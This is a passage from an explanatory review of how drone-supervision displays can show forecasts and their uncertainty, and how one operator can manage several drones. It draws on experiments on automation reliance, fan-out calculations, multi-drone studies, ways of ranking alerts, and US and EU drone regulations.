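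The way a forecast looks could make this worse. A review of unmanned vehicle control by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment in which airline pilots under time pressure made faster but less accurate decisions. They did not use all the information they had and tended to settle on whatever stood out most. On many displays, the most prominent item would be a thick coloured line across the map, while the wind speed used to calculate it is a small number in a corner. No experiment described here tested whether a bolder line draws more attention away from raw data, but the risk seems plausible.

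Rein and colleagues based their threshold only on studies whose participants had seen errors in training or at least knew that the aid was imperfect. The threshold therefore doesn't cover the danger of a first, unexpected error, which a new drone operator may face without any warning that the aid can be wrong.

However, operators can become less reliant on automation over time instead of more complacent. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019), 131 participants monitored several simulated drones for two hours with little to do. Their accuracy on the harder of two surveillance tasks fell, especially when the automation was unreliable, but they also depended on the automation less as the session went on. An operator near the end of a long shift might therefore make more mistakes and also ignore good advice.

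### Does showing uncertainty help?

One possible remedy is to show operators how uncertain the forecast is, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among the experiments on agent displays described earlier, one found better but slower decisions, and others found no significant benefit.

Alerts can show uncertainty with levels such as "possible conflict" and "probable conflict". *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2005) tested graded alerts on a cockpit traffic display and found that they did not make up for the disadvantages of false alarms. *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty* (Xu, Wickens and Rantanen, 2007) tested a three-level alert with 24 pilots as they estimated how close another aircraft would come. Rein and colleagues list that alert as 83 per cent reliable and report no significant advantage over working without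 it, although one of the two measured effects was large enough that a bigger study might have confirmed it.

People may also fail to use a stated uncertainty even when it is correct. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had to decide whether a signal was present, and an aid gave its own answer with an estimate of how certain it was. The aid would be right about 93 per cent of the time if signals and non-signals were equally common. The best strategy is to weight each opinion by its certainty, so that a confident aid overrules a hesitant person. Participants performed almost as badly as the least efficient strategies the study considered, and they combined the two opinions less efficiently than pairs of people did. They used the aid too little, which shows that a certainty estimate does not guarantee that people will rely on an aid the right amount.

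More fundamentally, the software can show only the uncertainty it has calculated. If the bridge display assumes a headwind of 3 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it will predict a charge of 31 per cent at landing, give or take about 1 percentage point. In the real headwind of 10 metres per second, the drone would have no charge left at landing. The narrow range would make the operator more confident in a forecast that is wrong by 31 percentage points.

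Showing uncertainty is most useful for gusts and other variation that the prediction model includes. It does little about old data or unfamiliar situations, which need other safeguards.

### Limiting the horizon and marking old data

A designer can stop drawing the forecast where its likely error becomes too large for the decision. If a drone does not correct for wind and is 4 metres from a column, an error of 1 metre per second in the wind estimate uses up that distance in four seconds, so a longer collision forecast would be unreliable. However, the operator and drone in the earlier example needed seven seconds to respond. The forecast is useful to that operator only if the wind estimate is accurate to within about 0.6 metres per second (4 ÷ 7). Otherwise, the drone needs an automatic brake or more distance from the column, because a shorter forecast would still leave the operator too little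 time to respond.

Aircraft makers already limit their predictions this way, as Garmin's six-second line shows. But the argument for doing so is mainly arithmetic, and none of the experiments described here measured whether people rely on a forecast more sensibly when the display shortens it.

Old data need a visible mark because a frozen symbol looks the same as the symbol of a hovering drone. Zellers, Breiholz and Koczo (2005), in *Graphical symbology for depicting traffic position, navigation uncertainty, and data quality*, patented cockpit symbols that show how uncertain another aircraft's position is, but the patent is not evidence that pilots do better with them. Showing the age of the data as text may not be enough, since it brought no clear gain in Wright and colleagues' 2016 experiment.

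One reason may be that the operator still has to work out what the age of an update means. "Last update 3 seconds ago" is harmless for a hovering drone, but a drone flying at 12 metres per second could have moved 36 metres in that time. The display could calculate this distance and show it as a circle that grows until the next update arrives. Any conflict warnings should also take the circle into account, since even small position errors produced false alarms in Mueller and colleagues' experiment.

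### Checking past forecasts and withdrawing bad ones

The display can also show how accurate its recent forecasts were, for example by marking where it predicted 30 seconds ago that the drone would be now. If the drone leaves for the van at an airspeed of 12 metres per second and the software assumes a headwind of 3 metres per second, the mark will be 270 metres along the route. If the real headwind is 10, the drone will have covered only 60 metres. The operator would see the error within half a minute, while the drone could still divert to the level ground at the end of the bridge.

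This works for short forecasts that come true whatever the operator does. It works badly for warnings because operators who heed them often prevent the predicted event. In the FAA's recorded traffic, for example, controllers had already resolved most of the conflicts, so engineers testing Conflict Probe shifted the recorded flights in time until enough of them conflicted. A drone company that only counted how many flights with warnings ended in the loss of the drone would conclude that most of its warnings were false, even if they had saved the drones.

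A record of past forecasts may help operators decide how far to trust a display, but it can't make a poor forecast useful. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students whose alerts were often false alarms did worse than those with no alerts, even though the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had answered correctly.

When conditions are outside the range in which engineers have tested the forecast, it may be safest to remove it from the display. The software can compare the measured wind, temperature and payload with the values in its test flights, and use the surprise index described earlier to catch changes it does not measure directly. Metzger and Parasuraman's result gives some support for removing the forecast, since controllers detected the conflict better with no aid than with an inaccurate one.

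But removing the forecast leaves the operator to do an unfamiliar calculation, probably in bad weather. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and others in which people who had used the most automated version of a fault-finding aid did worse when they had to work manually again. Manzey and colleagues recommended a medium level of automation where people need to keep their manual skills. For the bridge, operators could practise some flights without the forecast. When the wind goes beyond the tested range, the display could replace "31 per cent at landing" with the measured wind, the drone's ground speed, the distance to the nearest safe landing place and a message explaining why the forecast has gone.

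## What changes when one person supervises many drones?

Suppose the bridge company sends six drones to inspect the bridge, with one operator in the van. The operator now needs to know which drone will need help next, and when, more than where any one drone will be in ten seconds. The forecast has to include the operator as well as the drones, because a drone that needs help may have to wait while the operator deals with another.

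### How many drones can one person serve?

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe two measures that researchers commonly use. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can be expected to perform acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs, on average, to restore or maintain its performance. Together they give an estimate of *fan-out*, the largest number of vehicles one person can control effectively.

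Suppose each bridge drone works alone for four minutes on average and then needs one minute of attention. It takes up one minute in every five, so

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (4 + 1) / 1 = 5

This works perfectly only if the five drones ask for help in strict rotation. If both times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), a standard queueing calculation shows that a drone waits about 75 seconds on average for the operator. Hovering for that long uses 5 per cent of its charge. With three drones, the average wait is 28 seconds.

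*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) made a similar estimate for a simulated building inspection. Each drone needed relaunching about every 526 seconds, which took the operator 5 seconds. In a seven-minute session, each drone also had an average of 0.4 GPS errors, which took 38 seconds each, and 0.4 changes of route, which took 51 seconds each. Altogether, a drone needed the operator every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds. The 263 seconds already include the time the operator spends on the drone, so the fan-out is 263 / 24.8, or 10.6 drones.

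If GPS errors were twice as common, the same calculation would give 7.7. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound because real flights would involve radio delays and higher risks. More demanding work can lower the number much further. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Porat and others in which even experienced operators had difficulty managing three drones in complex settings.

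An average also hides problems that affect every drone at once. If the wind rises at the bridge, all six drones may need a decision in the same minute. If each decision takes one minute, the last drone waits five minutes for the operator and uses 20 per cent of its charge in that time.

### Simulating the operator as well as the drones

Crandall and colleagues built a model that simulates the whole team. It describes each vehicle by one of 22 states, such as waiting for a destination or carrying an object along a known path. The simulation then repeats four steps, drawing each result from recorded sessions in which the vehicles were in similar states at a similar point in the mission:

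1. It draws the time that the operator takes to choose the next vehicle. All the vehicles carry on meanwhile.
2. It draws which vehicle the operator chooses.
3. It draws how that vehicle's state changes while the operator works on it. The others continue unattended.
4. It draws how the vehicle will behave after the operator leaves it.

To test the model, the researchers had 64 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. Each team had eight minutes to collect objects from a building. The building then exploded, destroying any vehicles still inside. Participants collected more objects with each increase up to six vehicles, but they did not collect significantly more with eight than with six. They also lost more vehicles as the teams grew from two to six.

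The researchers built the model from the 16 participants who had the most basic system. They then used it to predict how the other participants would do with two improvements: software that helped them identify objects, and vehicles that could choose some destinations themselves. Most predictions fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the real results. However, participants with two self-directing vehicles lost more of them than the model predicted. Crandall and colleagues suggest that these participants may have trusted the vehicles too much, which the model could not represent, but they had no direct evidence of this.

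The model is meant to help designers compare systems before building them. A display could run the same kind of simulation from the team's present state and show the chance that two drones will need help at once. The experiment supports this use only indirectly, because it compared averages over many sessions, and predicting what one operator will do in the next five minutes is harder. The model also assumes that the vehicles work independently, so it would not cover drones that share a task or a landing pad.

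### A timeline of the operator's own work

A timeline can show such a forecast, with a block for each period when a drone will need attention. Suppose drone 2 will need two minutes of help with its photographs, starting in three minutes, and drone 5 will need a decision about its return in four minutes. The operator can see in advance that the blocks overlap by a minute and deal with drone 5 first.

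A forecast of the operator's workload differs from a timeline of the drones' tasks. A drone that photographs a pier for ten minutes has a long task bar but may need no attention, while a ten-second approval at the end could decide whether it gets home. The forecast would also need to show uncertain start times, since problems such as GPS failures can happen at any time. Helping early is not always best either. The swarm experiment with delayed video found that some robot teams do better if the operator waits for them to settle. None of the experiments described here tested whether a workload forecast improves decisions.

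### Showing problems and comparing plans

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has designed a display for fighter pilots who will manage several drones while flying. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, started from an abstraction hierarchy, as in ecological interface design, but kept only its top three levels permanently on the screen:

- The first level is the expected success rate of the whole mission.
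- The second is how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how much risk it carries.
- The third breaks these down into tasks, timing and use of resources, and into risks to the pilot's own aircraft, the drones and friendly forces.

Icons for the third level are light grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. The pilot can click on an icon to see details, such as a timeline of each drone's tasks. In one example, the success rate has fallen to 40 per cent, and red icons show that the causes are a danger to the drones and a problem with their tasks.

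When the planning software finds a problem, it can propose alternative plans. The display puts their bars and icons next to those of the current plan, and the pilot can show two plans on the map in different colours. This comparison is most useful when neither plan is better in every way, for example when one is more likely to complete the tasks but also more likely to lose drones.

The list of plan properties does not include the operator's workload, which can change the other figures. Suppose plan A for the bridge covers 16 piers and plan B covers 14. Plan A brings three drones to decision points at the same time, so one of them has to hover for four minutes while the operator is busy. If the simulation leaves out this wait, its forecast of that drone's charge at landing will be 16 percentage points too high, and plan A could look better only because of that omission.

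Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated the display with fighter pilots. In earlier simulator studies of the same icon design, airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal system states. This supports using coloured icons to help pilots notice problems, but it doesn't show that pilots would choose the better of two plans. They would also need to know what a 40 per cent success rate means, since a mission can succeed in part.

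### An assistant that reports changes in risk

NASA tested a simpler summary in a simulated wildfire mission. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to manage four drones that were mapping a fire and the progress of bulldozers. In half of the flights, an assistant showed a mission risk score from 0 to 100, with a small graph of the last four minutes. The score covered injuries, lost drones, delays and excessive workload. When the score was 50 or higher, the assistant also recommended an action, such as sending a drone back to base. Pilots could type "why" for the reason.

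Each pilot faced two kinds of problem, both with and without the assistant. In one, a single drone's battery began to drain too fast. In the other, a change in the weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

The researchers found no significant differences in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. Average workload was 20.9 with the assistant and 22.4 without it, and situation awareness was 27.3 with it and 27.4 without. Yet all ten pilots acted on the battery problem when they had the assistant, and only two did without it. Most of the others didn't notice the problem. All ten also acted on the weather when they had the assistant, and five did without it.

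In the battery problem, eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur less than once in 100 experiments. Response times were also shorter with the assistant (34 seconds for the weather problem, compared with 67 without it), but they leave out the pilots who never responded.

The ratings may not have shown the difference because pilots rated their own awareness. A pilot who never noticed the failing battery had no reason to give a low rating. Freezing the simulation and asking pilots which drone would have to land first would have revealed the difference.

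The experiment probably overstates how much a real assistant would help. The researchers scripted the changes in risk, so pilots never faced the false alarms and misses described earlier. The assistant also combined a warning with a recommended action, and all but one pilot followed its recommendations in both kinds of flight. The risk score alone might have helped much less. Several pilots wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation without having to ask.

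### Advice based on predicted results

Barr and colleagues' advising agent helps an operator use six simulated drones to search for missing people. It predicts the result of each action the operator could take, such as checking a possible sighting, freeing a stuck drone or changing how high the drones fly. It then lists the three actions with the best predicted results.

To make these predictions, the researchers recorded people doing the task without help. They used each person's typical speed and accuracy to simulate about 1,000 variations of these sessions, then trained a model on the simulations to estimate the long-term value of an action. The estimate therefore accounts for how long the action will take the operator.

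In the main experiment, each participant completed two 20-minute searches with the agent and two without it. With the agent, they found 20 per cent more targets and covered 26.2 per cent more of the search area. Workload was almost the same, at 57.5 with the agent and 58.9 without. Participants also changed the search settings 6.75 times with the agent, compared with 2.25 times without it, mostly on the agent's advice. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from reminders to adjust settings they would otherwise have neglected.

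The evidence for the larger area is stronger than the evidence for more targets. Barr and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only improvements. Their p-value of 0.04 for the targets would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test, above the usual limit of 0.05. The experiment tested advice based on predictions, so it can't show whether operators would have done as well or better if they had seen the predictions instead.

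### Fifteen drones on a virtual table

FleetScape uses a headset to show the drones, their planned points and the buildings in a three-dimensional miniature of the area on a virtual table. Six experienced pilots supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each. The researchers froze each session three times and asked factual questions, including how many drones were likely to stop working automatically within the next minute.

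| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of drone status fell mostly as the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones, while their awareness of the mission changed little. With small fleets, pilots adjusted routes to speed up the inspection. With 15 drones, they mostly left the fleet alone and responded to alerts. One pilot said that 5 would be comfortable in the real world, 10 would be "pushing it", and 15 was only for a simulator.

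The drop in points per drone with 15 drones is less informative than it looks, because there were only 532 points to inspect. If each point counted once, 15 drones could have averaged at most 35.5 even with perfect supervision. They averaged 32.1, about 90 per cent of that maximum.

The study had six pilots and no other display for comparison, so it can't show whether the virtual table helped. The score for the question about the next minute fell from 0.83 with 5 drones to 0.61 with 15, but the researchers marked an answer by whether it fitted the pilot's stated reason. A pilot could therefore score well by giving a sensible reason and still be wrong about which drones would stop.

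### Why every extra forecast costs attention

Suppose each drone has three forecasts on the screen and the operator needs two seconds to read each one. Checking one drone takes six seconds, checking six takes 36, and checking 15 takes a minute and a half. The drone drifting towards the column in the earlier example would hit it in eight seconds, long before the operator could finish checking even six drones.

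False alarms add up in the same way. If each of 15 drones has two kinds of warning, and each warning gives one false alarm an hour, the operator gets a false alarm every two minutes on average. Handling them at 25 seconds each takes more than a fifth of the operator's time.

Where a message appears also affects whether operators notice it. Barr and colleagues first put the agent's advice and the drones' alerts in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to answer the alerts and often missed the advice, so the researchers put both in one list with different colours. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with an early version of FleetScape, which automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots reached the drone faster but lost track of the wider mission.

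A more intrusive message can still be worth the interruption. *Human Swarm Interface with Predictive AI for Onsite Incident Commander*, a student project by Jensen, Lundbo and Rønsholt (2021), tested pop-ups that marked possible people in the water. Its ten participants performed best with the intrusive version. The software identified people and did not forecast what the drones would do, so the result applies only to how to deliver an urgent message.

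### Ranking and grouping alerts

Xu and colleagues recommend sorting alerts by urgency and impact, and giving priority to combinations of problems, such as a low battery and a lost GPS signal. But sorting by urgency can give a different order from sorting by impact, as might happen with alerts from three drones at the bridge.

| Drone | Chance of loss if ignored | Chance of loss if handled in time | Operator must start within | Time needed |
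|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: GPS signal lost | 20% | 18% | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B: low battery | 15% | 1% | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| C: blurred photographs | 0% | 0% | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

If the operator takes the earliest deadline first, C takes the first two minutes and the operator misses the chance to save B. Starting with A, the greatest danger, is worse because it takes three minutes, so the operator misses both other deadlines. Ranking by how much the operator can reduce the risk puts B first. The operator finishes with B after 30 seconds, starts C before its deadline and still reaches A in time.

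This ranking requires two forecasts for each drone, one with help and one without. Barr and colleagues' agent comes closest, since it ranks actions by their predicted results. NASA's score rises with the danger, whether or not the pilot can do much about it. Even a ranking by benefit can fail when a long task delays several short ones, so the software should simulate the whole sequence of tasks before recommending which to do first.

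Grouping helps when one cause affects several drones. If strong wind threatens all six drones, one alert and one return command are much quicker to handle than six of each. NASA's pilots could recall all four drones together when the weather changed. FleetScape's pilots suggested grouping drones by the building they were inspecting, which would also make it easier to see where work was falling behind.

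However, grouping drones can hide the one that needs a different command. If five bridge drones can get back to the van and the sixth can't, ordering all six to return would make the sixth come down in the water. Before the operator sends a group command, the display should check the predicted result for every drone and list the exceptions separately.

### What the rules require

US rules for routine remote supervision were still unfinished in late 2026. The existing rule, Part 107, covers drones under 55 pounds, according to Crassidis in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule*. Pilots must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants an exception. Part 107 also limits pilots to one drone at a time unless they have a waiver, and it does not specify what their displays must show.

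A new rule, Part 108, will cover drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so any display requirements were not yet settled.

The European Union's 2019 regulation on drone operations generally requires authorisation, based on a risk assessment, for flights beyond visual line of sight. The usual assessment method, SORA, evaluates whether the operator's interface suits the mission but does not require it to show particular forecasts. A company that wanted one person to supervise six drones would therefore have to make its own case that the display is suitable. A fan-out calculation would be weak evidence by itself. A test like NASA's, in which one battery quietly starts to fail while the other drones fly normally, would show whether the operator notices in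 time.
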